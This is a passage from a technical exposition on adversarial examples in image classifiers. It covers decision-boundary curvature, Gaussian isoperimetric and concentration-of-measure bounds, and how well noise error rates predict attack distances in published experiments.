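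They also tested VGG-19 with noise at the scale the subspace tests did not reach. For 200 ImageNet images, they increased the length of the random noise until 1.5% of the answers changed. They compared that length with an estimate based on √n times the length of the smallest perturbation an attack found, using a constant fitted to a linear classifier of MNIST digits. The estimate was accurate for the deep network too. For VGG-19, at least, the boundary seems flat enough for the √n scaling to hold under purely random noise.

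### What researchers have measured

Curvature can be measured directly using second derivatives. Let F be the difference between the network's scores for two classes, so that F = 0 on the boundary. The curvature in a direction along the boundary is, up to sign, the second derivative of F in that direction divided by the length of F's gradient. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) calculated all the principal curvatures at the nearest boundary point for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using LeNet and a deeper network called Network in Network. For both networks, the large majority of the principal curvatures were close to zero, and a few were clearly positive or negative.

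The strongly curved directions were largely the same for different images. The part of random noise that lay in the subspace spanned by 200 shared directions had 25% of the noise's length, about what would be expected by chance for 200 dimensions out of 3,072. For adversarial perturbations, it was 64% on LeNet and 60% on Network in Network. LeNet also made far more errors when noise lay inside the subspace than when noise of the same length lay outside it.

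A boundary can therefore be flat in random sections and still bend strongly in some directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for directions in which the boundary bends towards many different images at once. Using only 100 training images, they found a small subspace of such directions for LeNet on CIFAR-10, while random sections of the same network's boundary were comparatively very flat. They then drew random vectors from the subspace, each a fifth as long as random noise must be to change the network's answer on most images. Adding the same one of these vectors to every validation image changed the answer on nearly 85% of them.

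These few directions plausibly have little effect under Gaussian noise, but "approximately zero" is too vague to show that the rest of the boundary is flat enough. At σ = 0.1, a mean curvature of 0.015 is enough to double the half-space prediction or reduce it to nothing, and it could look like zero on a plot scaled to show the strongly curved directions.

The sign of the mean curvature also matters, but it depends on the order in which the two scores are subtracted, so signs from different papers aren't always comparable. For Paiton and colleagues, positive curvature means that the boundary bends towards the image, the opposite of κ in the bowl-shaped example. They measured principal curvatures for 50 CIFAR-10 test images and found both signs at every boundary point. For ordinarily trained networks, the mean near clean images tended to be negative, so on average the boundary bent away from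 the image. In their 2017 measurements, Fawzi and colleagues also found a bias towards what they call negative curvature.

If the boundary bends away from the image on average, noise causes fewer errors than it would with a flat boundary at the same distance. The nearest error is then closer than the half-space distance predicted from the error rate. Several class boundaries around an image have the opposite effect. These effects can partly cancel, so close agreement between prediction and measurement does not by itself prove that the boundary is flat.

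Paiton and colleagues also report that earlier methods of estimating curvature were inaccurate, so the curvature magnitudes reported in 2017 are less certain than the general pattern. They reproduce part of that pattern, finding much stronger curvature in subspaces built from adversarial directions than in random ones. They leave networks with non-smooth functions such as ReLU to future work. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) proposes measuring the volume of a layer around the boundary instead. Varying the layer's thickness could in principle yield curvature estimates, but the paper does not include any.

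### Two extreme error sets

Two artificial error sets, again with σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, show that the half-space prediction at a clean point can be far too high or far too low.

The first error set is everything outside a ball centred on the image, which puts the nearest error at about 5.7 when the error rate is 1%. This is the largest distance possible at that error rate, whatever the boundary looks like. If every error is at least d away, μ cannot exceed the probability that the noise is at least d long, and that probability is 1% when d is 5.7. A 1% error rate therefore guarantees an error within 5.7 of the image, but this distance is slightly more than the typical length of the noise, so we learn little more from the guarantee than from the noisy errors.

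If the error set is a ball of radius 1 whose edge lies 0.05 from the image, an adversary needs a perturbation of only 0.05. A noisy copy is typically about 5.6 from the ball's centre, and the probability that it lands inside is less than 1 in 10¹⁶⁰⁰. A half-space with the same error rate would lie more than 8 from the image. Shrinking the ball while keeping its edge in place lowers the error rate further, so no nonzero error rate, however small, rules out an error right next to a clean point.

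A network's boundary presumably doesn't resemble either ball, and the tests on VGG-19 support that for one network, but no theorem guarantees it for a clean point. In the first example, the clean image is 5.7 from the nearest error, but its noisy copies lie in a thin shell about 5.54 from the clean image, so a typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error. This closeness depends much less on the shape chosen for the boundary.

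## What concentration of measure proves

No boundary could keep noisy copies much farther from an error than the ball in the last example does. If a classifier gets 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. This distance matches the half-space prediction, but here it is an upper limit on the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error, and it holds for a boundary of any shape.

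### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Enlarge an error set E by a distance ε, so that it also includes every point within ε of an error. Noise lands in the enlarged set exactly when the noisy point is at most ε from an error. The probability that the set gains depends on its shape. In the mid-1970s Borell and, independently, Sudakov and Tsirelson proved that half-spaces gain the least. For a noisy point x = x₀ + z and any error set with noise error rate μ,

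P[d(x, E) ≤ ε] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

The two sides are equal if E is a half-space. Its boundary lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the clean image. Enlarging E by ε moves the boundary ε closer to the image, which adds ε/σ to the threshold Φ⁻¹(μ).

The right-hand side reaches ½ when Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ = 0, or ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so the median distance from a noisy point to the nearest error is at most the half-space prediction. (If μ is at least ½, the median is zero because at least half of the noisy points are errors.) As Ford and colleagues state, among models with the same error rate under noise, the most robust are those whose error set is a half-space.

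The table gives the smallest possible share of noisy points within a distance ε of an error at σ = 0.1.

| Distance ε | μ = 10% | μ = 1% | μ = 0.1% | μ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39% | 9% | 1.8% | 0.009% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 37% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 75% | 46% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 99.7% | 95% | 82% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 99.6% | 97% | 60% |

The input dimension n does not appear in the inequality, so the same figures hold for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

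Sets of other shapes gain probability faster than a half-space when enlarged. If the errors are everything outside a ball centred on the clean image and μ is 1%, enlarging the set by 0.1 raises its probability to 18%, compared with 9% for a half-space. Many thin sheets of errors spread through the shell of noisy points would gain probability even faster. The inequality therefore limits how far away errors can be, but not how close.

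The distance to E also varies little from one noisy copy to another. Moving a point changes its distance to E by at most the length of the move. In *Gaussian noise stability and Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, Alt uses the same inequality to show that any function with this property exceeds its median by more than t with probability at most Φ(−t/σ). At σ = 0.1, at most 2.3% of an image's noisy copies are therefore more than 0.2 farther from an error than the median copy.

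### Why half-spaces grow least

In the plane, a disc has the shortest perimeter for its area, so it gains the least area when it grows by a thin margin. On the surface of a sphere, a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off, gains the least area. Alt describes the Gaussian inequality as an infinite-dimensional version of the result for spheres, and this connection gives a short proof sketch.

As N grows well beyond n, the first n coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius σ√N in N + 1 dimensions behave more and more like independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. We can lift the error set E onto this sphere by taking every point whose first n coordinates lie in E. For large N, the lifted set covers a fraction of about μ of the sphere. When we enlarge it by ε, it covers at least as much of the sphere as a cap of the same initial size enlarged by ε.

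Dropping coordinates never makes two points farther apart, so every point of the enlarged lifted set has its first n coordinates within ε of E. Enlarging E by ε therefore adds at least as much probability as enlarging the cap. A cap contains the points whose component in one direction exceeds a threshold, so in the limit it becomes a half-space.

Mossel and Neeman, in *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability*, recount that mathematicians needed about 25 more years to show that only half-spaces attain the limit, apart from differences of probability zero. They also prove that a set with probability ½ that grows almost as slowly as a half-space must nearly coincide with one, and their bound on the difference does not depend on the dimension. Results of this kind suggest that if a network comes close to the limit, its error set differs from a half-space only in a region that has low probability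 under the noise. That region may still include the clean image, since a sufficiently thin spike of errors has almost no probability.

Without an attack, we could test how flat the boundary is at the scale of the noise by counting errors in pairs of noisy copies of an image, where the noise in the two copies has a correlation of ½ in every coordinate. Borell proves that, for a given error rate μ, half-spaces also maximize the probability that both copies are errors. With μ = 1%, if the first copy is an error, the second is an error with a probability of at most 13%. Mossel and Neeman prove that only half-spaces reach this limit and that any error set that comes close to it must be close to a half-space.

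### The clean image can be an exception

The isoperimetric inequality bounds the distance from a typical noisy copy of an image to the nearest error, and in high dimension the clean image is very different from a typical noisy copy. Depending on which way the bowl-shaped boundary from the previous section bends, the clean image can be much closer to an error than a typical noisy copy is, or much farther away, and the inequality holds in both cases.

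For noisy images, however, the result is strong. Suppose a person can still recognise the noisy copies of an image, and the classifier mislabels μ = 1% of them at σ = 0.1. Then at least half of the copies are either already mislabelled or can be made so by a further perturbation of length 0.23 or less. No training method can avoid this without lowering μ. To keep half of the copies more than 0.5 from an error, μ must be below 3 in 10 million.

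### Replacing noise with data

The same argument would explain adversarial examples for clean images if clean images came from a distribution with concentration of measure. The ordinary test error rate would then replace μ. We know the exact distribution of the Gaussian noise, but nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so each theorem about clean images has to assume one. The error set in these theorems includes misclassified inputs of every class, not only those near one image.

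*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, studies a task simple enough to analyse completely. The classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, an input lies on. Most experiments used inputs of dimension n = 500.

A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack restricted to the inner sphere, where the correct label cannot change, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on that sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

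The paper's theorem bounds the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. Among all error sets of a given size, a cap keeps errors farthest away on average. In high dimension, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that covers a fraction μ of the sphere therefore begins about

−Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n

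from the equator, where most random points lie. This is the half-space prediction with σ = 1/√n. At n = 500, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10, and a rate of 0.1% limits it to about 0.14.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with the average distance to the nearest error in 60 trained networks of three designs, ranging from a simple quadratic network to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. The average distance was close to the limit wherever the error rate was high enough to measure. For a few networks, the measured distance was slightly above the limit, presumably because the attack did not always find the nearest error.

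The network with no observed errors was probably not close to the limit, though. If its errors formed a cap at an average distance of 0.18, they would cover about 3 in 100,000 points on the inner sphere, and 10 million samples would have produced nearly 300 errors instead of none. Its errors must therefore be closer to typical points than its error rate requires, so even in this idealised task, concentration of measure only sets an upper limit on the distance.

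The quadratic network shows how errors can be rare yet close to correctly classified points. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, and it makes no errors only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 coefficients were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points. A random point has a small component in every direction, so the effects of the wrong coefficients average out. An adversary can move the point along the directions where the boundary is most distorted. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples.

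The sphere theorem depends on the classifier making some errors. A rule that compares the length of the input with 1.15 makes none, and every data point is 0.15 from its boundary. In response to *Adversarial Spheres*, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a robust classifier for this task from distances between data points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about √2 apart, while points on the outer sphere are farther apart. If we link all pairs closer than a threshold just above √2, the inner points form one connected group and the outer points remain isolated. A small perturbation of a new point does not change which group it belongs to.

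### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a generative model that draws a latent vector from a standard Gaussian distribution and maps it to an image. The important assumption is that this mapping is smooth. In the simplest version, a change of length t in the latent vector changes the image by at most Lt, for some constant L.

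Any classifier of these images also divides the latent space into regions, one for each label. Applying the isoperimetric inequality to each region shows that many latent vectors lie close to a different region, and smoothness carries this closeness over to the images. If no label covers more than half of the images, the fraction of images within η of a differently labelled one is at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/2L²).

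At η = 2L, this bound is 83%. With 100 latent dimensions, the average length of a latent vector is about 10. If the generator is scaled so that images have the same average length, and L = 1, a perturbation about a fifth as long as a typical image is enough to change the label of at least 83% of images. As the number of latent dimensions grows with L fixed, the required perturbation becomes shorter relative to the image.

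More classes lower the limit further, since each region becomes smaller. With ten equally likely classes and 100 latent dimensions, at least a quarter of latent vectors are within 0.16 of a differently labelled one, which is 1.6% of a latent vector's typical length. For two classes, the limit is exact if the boundary is flat, but other boundaries can put latent vectors much closer to the other class. If the classes alternate in a chequerboard of unit cubes in 100 dimensions, at least 63% of latent vectors lie within 0.01 of the other class, while the general bound for two equally likely classes guarantees only 0.8%.

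Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi calculated their limits for images from generators trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They compared the limits with the shortest perturbations they could find with an attack. The table gives the perturbation length within which a quarter of images change label, as a fraction of the average length of an image.

| Images and classifier | Theoretical limit | Found by the attack |
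|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The limit for CIFAR-10 is 500 times the perturbation length the attack needed against the ordinary network, and 50 times the length it needed against the adversarially trained one. Part of the gap may come from the bound, which uses a single smoothness estimate for the whole generator and can therefore be pessimistic. In the latent space, where the bound does not use this estimate, the limit for the CIFAR-10 networks was only about 4 to 6 times the length the attack needed.

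The gap narrows but remains large if the perturbed image must also come from the generator, rather than being any change to the pixels. For the ordinary Wide ResNet, the attack then needed a perturbation of 0.0059. The theory allows a better ratio between the two kinds of perturbation. Any classifier can be modified to replace each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and classify that instead. The smallest arbitrary perturbation that changes the modified classifier's output is then at least half as large as the smallest one that stays within the generator's range.

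This theorem's bound depends on the share of images in each class, not on the error rate, so it applies even to a perfect classifier. It guarantees that some nearby image gets a different label, but that label might be correct. If the assumptions hold and the bound is small, human judgements must also change under small perturbations. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi conclude that if human vision is robust, a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space cannot be a correct model of natural images.

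### Images spread through the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dispense with the generator. They assume only that the images of a class do not crowd too densely into any part of the cube of possible images, where each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density of the class, with a uniform distribution over the cube having density 1. If the classifier gives this label to at most half of the cube, then a random image of the class has a differently labelled point within ε, or the classifier already gets it wrong, with probability at least

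1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For uniformly distributed images, U = 1, and the bound is 93% at ε = 0.5 and 99.97% at ε = 1, regardless of n. These distances are very short compared with the diagonal of the cube for CIFAR-10, which is 55.

Real images are far from uniform, and U can be enormous in high dimension. If a class fills a box that spans 80% of the range of every coordinate, its density at n = 3,072 is about 10²⁹⁸, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε exceeds about 10. For a box that spans half of each range, ε must exceed about 18. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, which confines images to a much smaller volume than either box. If the images lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the surface with a little random noise to make the density finite, but it could still be too high for a useful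 bound.

They also show that a higher dimension alone does not make robustness harder. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels multiplies the dimension by b². Both the images and the smallest perturbation that can defeat every possible classifier become exactly b times as long in L2 norm, so the relative difficulty stays the same. Ordinary training still produced less robust classifiers on the enlarged digits, which must be due to the training method rather than a limit in the data.

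A comparison at nearly equal dimension suggests that the variety of the images matters instead. With or without adversarial training, networks for CIFAR-10 (3,072 dimensions) were much easier to fool than networks for MNIST enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 dimensions). Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of the difference to CIFAR-10 images being more spread out. This agrees with their theorem, but they cannot calculate U for either collection, so the comparison does not show that a theoretical limit caused the difference.

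### More general distributions

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, extends the argument to any combination of input distribution and distance measure that has concentration of measure. One example is a distribution with n independent coordinates, where distance is the number of coordinates that differ. Classical inequalities show that a random input is then, on average, at most √(n·ln(1/μ)/2) changed coordinates from an error set of probability μ. For n = 3,072 and μ = 1%, this is 84 coordinates. Twice as many changes, 168 or 5.5% of all coordinates, are enough to reach an error from at least 99% of inputs. For n = 150,528, the corresponding share is 0.8%.

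A nearby error may exist but be hard to find. For distributions with independent coordinates, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) later gave polynomial-time attacks that find one by changing only a vanishing fraction of the coordinates, provided the initial error rate is not negligibly small. This is consistent with the hardness of finding the nearest error, because the attacks only need to find one that is near enough.

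*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) uses a condition called a transportation-cost inequality. It limits the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The limit depends on a constant σ and on how much the two distributions differ. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ satisfies the condition, as do many other distributions whose tails fall off at least as quickly.

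To obtain a bound, let q be the probability of being more than ε from an error. Under the condition, reshaping the whole distribution into its error part costs at most σ√(2 ln(1/μ)), and reshaping it into the part far from errors costs at most σ√(2 ln(1/q)). Those two parts are at least ε apart, so the costs must add up to at least ε. Therefore, once ε exceeds σ√(2 ln(1/μ)),

q ≤ exp(−(ε − σ√(2 ln(1/μ)))²/2σ²).

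With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of the inputs lie within 0.42 of an error and at least 95% within 0.55. The Gaussian inequality gives 0.23 and 0.40, so the bounds under the more general condition are less than twice as large. For images, it is hard to establish that the condition holds with a σ small enough for these bounds to be useful.

### Do real images concentrate enough?

The isoperimetric inequality still holds for a Gaussian distribution with different standard deviations in different directions, provided σ is replaced by the largest of them, s. The farthest possible error set is then a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction of greatest variation. For real data, this suggests comparing s with the typical length of a data point. Pixel noise has the same small standard deviation in every direction, so s is only 1/√n of its typical length. Images vary much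 more in some directions than in others, so s can be a substantial fraction of their length. When it is, the upper limit on the distance to an error is too large to explain small adversarial perturbations.

Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST, where about 100 of the 784 directions account for most of the variation. They placed a half-space across the direction of greatest variation so that it contained 1% of the images. The average distance from a test image to this half-space was 6.59. Another half-space, across a direction of low variation, contained only 0.01% of the images, but the average distance to it was 0.084.

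An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3 to the nearest error that an attack found. The reported figures for an adversarially trained network were 1.4% and 5.0. An error rate of 1% on MNIST therefore does not by itself force errors to be as close as they are for ordinary networks. A working classifier must also place boundaries between the digits, so the best achievable distance may be smaller than the half-space's 6.59. Adversarial training nevertheless increased the distance without a large reduction in test error.

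Mahloujifar, Zhang, Mahmoody and Evans (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general method for this kind of test. They search a family of simple sets for one that contains a required share of the data and gains as little additional data as possible when enlarged. They then measure the set on fresh data, because a set overfitted to the training sample can look better than it is. Any set found this way shows that concentration of measure cannot force a worse result than that set gives. For standard image collections, they estimated that concentration permits more robustness than trained classifiers achieve.

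In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched half-spaces instead. They found sets that gained even less than those in the earlier study, which widened the gap. They concluded that concentration of measure in the data does not explain the vulnerability of current classifiers. The evidence is strong against the simplest explanation, that test error alone makes nearby errors unavoidable. It does not show that anyone can train a classifier that labels images accurately and also reaches the permitted robustness.

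In *Adversarial Examples Might Be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are confined to regions of small volume, and they give conditions under which such confinement makes one possible. They call this property "concentration", although it is almost the opposite of concentration of measure. Small volume alone is not enough, because two thin regions can still lie next to each other. But if each class occupies its own region and any two regions are more than 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the nearest region makes no errors within r of any data point. The two spheres, which are 0.3 apart, are an example.

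More recent work has not settled whether these results apply to real images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) applies isoperimetric inequalities to convolutional networks with random weights, so it leaves open how training affects them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the sphere theorem as "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible", and doubts that the mechanism alone can explain practical adversarial examples.

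Adversarial training often makes classifiers more robust while increasing their errors on clean images. Ford and colleagues point out that this is compatible with the claim that test error makes adversarial examples unavoidable, because a classifier far from the theoretical limit can become more robust even as its accuracy on clean images falls. Further robustness would require fewer errors only once the classifier came close to the limit. Ford and colleagues' own bound uses the error rate on noisy images, so an increase in errors on clean ones does not conflict with it either.

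## How closely trained networks follow the prediction

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space prediction on five networks, one image at a time. For each image, they found the σ at which 1% of its noisy copies were errors, multiplied that σ by 2.33, and compared the result with the shortest perturbation an attack found. Of the three CIFAR-10 networks, one had ordinary training, one had Gaussian augmentation up to σ = 0.4, and one had adversarial training. Of the two ImageNet networks, one had ordinary training and the other had the same Gaussian augmentation. They did not include an adversarially trained ImageNet network because they found no publicly available one that was robust enough.

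Most results lie close to the line d = 2.33σ, where those of a linear classifier would fall. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are no closer to an image than one would expect, given how often the same network fails under noise.

The adversarially trained network departs furthest from the line, and PGD found its nearest errors farther away than its noise error rate predicts. This may be because PGD overestimates the distance more on a network trained to resist it, because the boundary bends towards the image on average, or because several boundaries surround the image. With ten classes, several flat boundaries could add at most 31% to the distance. Ford and colleagues show the deviation in a plot but give no average ratio, so it is hard to say whether that would be enough to explain it.

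The agreement may be somewhat looser than it looks in the plot, for two reasons. First, each point shows the medians for 50 test images, and its bars cover only the middle half of them, so individual images can be far off the line without this showing in the plot. Second, the attack searched only for perturbations up to length 1. The line reaches that length at σ = 0.43, so any image that withstands stronger noise must appear below the line, however far away its nearest error is.

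### Individual images

For the ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.08 received the label "miniature poodle". The half-space prediction from that rate is an L2 distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error. The targeted attack found one at 0.189, about a quarter closer.

The untargeted attack found a much closer error, at a distance of 0.024, which the network labeled "indri" (a lemur). If the boundary with that class were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would be on the wrong side of it. Ford and colleagues do not report how many copies the network labeled "indri". Either the network often misclassifies noisy copies of this image, or the boundary near that error is far from flat.

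A CIFAR-10 image in their appendix fits the prediction better. An ordinary network misclassified about 1.7% of its noisy copies at σ = 0.05, so the predicted distance to the nearest error was 0.106, and PGD found an error at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the misclassified noisy copies of this image. Averaging cancels what differs between the copies and keeps what they share. The network misclassified the average too, although it lay only 0.33 from the image, compared with about 2.8 for a single noisy copy. If the boundary were flat, the average would approach a distance of about 0.12, just beyond the boundary, as more errors were included. The average of a finite sample would lie farther out because some of the noise would not have cancelled.

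They also drew two-dimensional slices through the space of images. In the slices for the panda and for a CIFAR-10 image, the error found by random noise and the error found by PGD belong to one connected region whose edge looks straight. At least in these slices, the adversarial error is the part of a large region of errors closest to the image, not an isolated pocket of the kind Szegedy and colleagues had described.

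In a slice through a clean image and two random errors, the boundary appears far from the image. A flat boundary would look the same, because each random error has only a small component along the boundary's normal, so the slice runs almost parallel to the boundary. A flat boundary 0.106 from the image would appear about 1.7 away in such a slice. A slice through the clean image, a PGD error and a random error does not resemble a half-space when the two errors have different labels, because it cuts through the regions of at least three classes.

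### Noisy copies and the isoperimetric bound

In a separate experiment, Ford and colleagues attacked noisy copies instead of clean images. They drew 1,000 copies of each test image, ran PGD for 200 steps from every copy, which takes about 200,000 gradient computations per image, and took the median distance to an error. This let them compare the networks with the proven limit set by the isoperimetric inequality.

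The measured medians were close to the limit for all five networks, so the noisy copies could not have been much farther from an error for any network with the same noise error rates. PGD overestimates distances, so the true medians may be somewhat lower. But an attack that overestimated them badly would tend to produce medians above the limit, which true medians cannot exceed.

Adversarial training increased the median distance to the nearest error on CIFAR-10, mainly because it lowered the error rate under noise. At clean images, the adversarially trained network's distance also exceeded the half-space prediction. If that excess is real, it does not carry over to typical noisy copies, whose median distance cannot exceed the same prediction.

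### When random noise finds nothing

Another group reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, argue that random noise is a very inefficient way to detect adversarial examples. Their first theorem concerns a flat boundary at distance d from an image and perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R around the image, with R at least d. The probability that such a perturbation crosses the boundary is at most

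½(1 − d²/R²)^(n/2).

The boundary cuts a cap off the ball. This cap fits inside a half-ball of radius √(R² − d²), centred on the boundary point nearest the image, so the half-ball's volume is an upper bound on the cap's. Volume in n dimensions grows as the n-th power of the radius, so the half-ball has a fraction ½(1 − d²/R²)^(n/2) of the full ball's volume. If R is a fixed multiple of d, this fraction shrinks exponentially as n grows. For a CIFAR-10 image and R = 5d, it is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸.

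Sutton and colleagues tested this on trained networks. They split CIFAR-10 into its 45 pairs of classes and trained a small convolutional network to tell each pair apart. For every correctly classified image, they looked for an adversarial perturbation. If they found one, they tried 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the adversarial perturbation. In high dimensions, almost all of these random perturbations are nearly as long as the radius.

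The results are medians over nine of the pairs. The attack succeeded on 90% of the correctly classified test images. The table shows how many of the successfully attacked images the network misclassified under at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations. For comparison, it also gives the error rate that Gaussian noise of the same length would cause if the boundary were flat and the attack had found the nearest error.

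| Noise length ÷ attack length | Flat boundary: error rate per draw | Flat boundary: images with at least one error in 2,000 draws | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 10⁻¹⁶⁸ | practically none | 0.17% |
| 5 | 7 × 10⁻²⁹ | practically none | 2.57% |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.003% | 40.57% |

(For uniform draws from a ball, the exact rates at 5 and 10 times the attack length are slightly lower, 2 × 10⁻²⁹ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.)

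For most of the images, none of the 2,000 random perturbations caused an error, even at ten times the length of the attack. Sutton and colleagues call this apparent stability a paradox.

### The same formula at different noise lengths

The two papers agree about flat boundaries. They differ in how they choose the length of the noise. Ford and colleagues fix the noise error rate and look for the σ that produces it. Sutton and colleagues fix the length of the noise relative to the attack. If the noise is k times as long as the distance to the boundary, then σ = kd/√n, and the half-space relation becomes

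μ = Φ(−√n/k).

Sutton and colleagues stopped at k = 10, where the predicted error rate for a CIFAR-10 image is the 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in the table. Ford and colleagues measured at an error rate of 1%, which corresponds to k = 24. The predicted error rate rises by a factor of several hundred thousand between these two noise lengths.

A few thousand samples of random noise can therefore reveal a nearby flat boundary if the noise vectors are long enough. The probability in the theorem is exponentially small because k stays fixed as n grows. If k instead grows like √n, which happens when σ stays fixed relative to d, the error rate does not depend on n.

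Sutton and colleagues describe such a case, in which two classes fill the two halves of a ball and the decision boundary is the flat face where the halves meet. In high dimension, almost every point lies within a few multiples of 1/√n of that face, so d shrinks as n grows while the length of the noise stays the same. A random perturbation as long as the ball's radius causes an error about a quarter of the time, however large n is. If a gap of fixed width separates the halves, the error rate falls exponentially with n. They conclude that adversarial examples are hard to find with random noise because there is a margin between the data and the boundary.

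Noise that is long enough may also be too strong for a fair test. The attacks in their experiment often had an average length of about 1.2, and noise 24 times as long would need σ = 0.52 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Ford and colleagues found distances of 0.1 to 0.2 for individual images, and noise 24 times as long as those needs a σ below 0.1.

### Why the networks made so many random errors

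The observed error rates are low, but far higher than a flat boundary at the distance found by the attack would produce. The most obvious possible cause is the attack itself. It computes the gradient of the loss once, at the clean image, and tries 256 lengths between 0 and 5 in that direction. This is an L2 version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from Goodfellow and colleagues. The distance it finds is an upper bound on the true distance, as Sutton and colleagues state.

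The attack would not have to overshoot by much. An image has an even chance of at least one error in 2,000 draws if the error rate per draw is about 0.035%. When the noise is ten times as long as the attack, a flat boundary produces that rate if its distance from the image is 61% of the attack's length. The distance must be 31% for noise five times as long as the attack, and 12% for noise twice as long. The table would look roughly as it does if the attack overshot the true distance by a factor of at least 1.6 on two images in five and by at least 3.3 on one in forty. Neither figure seems surprising for an attack that never corrects its direction.

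Two example images in the paper support this. For a picture of a cat, the attack found a perturbation of length 1.94, and 83 of 2,000 random perturbations of length 19.4 caused errors. The half-space prediction from that error rate is 0.61, less than a third of the length the attack found. For an aeroplane, the attack found a perturbation of length 0.39, and 4 of 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long caused errors, which gives a prediction of 0.20. These images are not typical, because random errors did occur on them, but they suggest that the boundary was much closer than the lengths found by the attack.

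For a few images, the attack certainly missed a closer error, because some random perturbations no longer than the attack's also caused errors. This was most common for the bird and cat pair, where it happened to 0.26% of the attackable test images, or about four. The spacing of the trial lengths could explain these cases. The attack tries lengths about 0.02 apart, so the shortest it can record is 0.02, even if the boundary is only 0.001 away. Random noise of length 0.02 would then have a good chance of crossing the boundary at least once in 2,000 draws.

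Boundaries that bend towards the image could also raise the rates. For the bowl-shaped boundary described earlier, a radius of curvature about 130 times the distance would give an even chance of an error at ten times the attack length. But it would produce practically no errors at five times the attack length, so the 2.57% would need stronger curvature or another cause. Paiton and colleagues found that boundaries bend away from clean images on average, which would make random errors rarer. This makes curvature a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Sutton and colleagues used different networks.

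Class pairs with longer attacks generally had higher failure rates under noise, which could be explained by attacks that overshot or by boundary curvature. In the 11 pairs with an average attack length of 0.70 or less on test images, between 5% and 34% of attackable images failed under noise ten times as long as the attack, and only one of these pairs exceeded 19%. In the 15 pairs with an average above 1.2, between 23% and 52% failed. A long attack may be one that overshot, but a boundary of a given curvature also shifts more, relative to its distance, when the noise is longer. Running a stronger attack on the same images would help to separate the two explanations. If it found errors at about 60% of the recorded length on two images in five, curvature would hardly be needed as an explanation.

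Random errors were much rarer on ImageNet, as the formula predicts for a higher dimension. Sutton and colleagues tested two pretrained networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and found attacks for 94% and 97% of the correctly classified images. Under noise ten times as long as the attack, the networks misclassified only 2.5% and 1.4% of the attackable images at least once. A flat boundary at the attack's distance would again cause almost no such errors. For an even chance of one, the boundary would have to lie at 9% of the attack's recorded length. The spacing of the trial lengths may matter more here, because the nearest error to an ImageNet image can be only about one step away, as it was for the panda.

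### Between random noise and an attack

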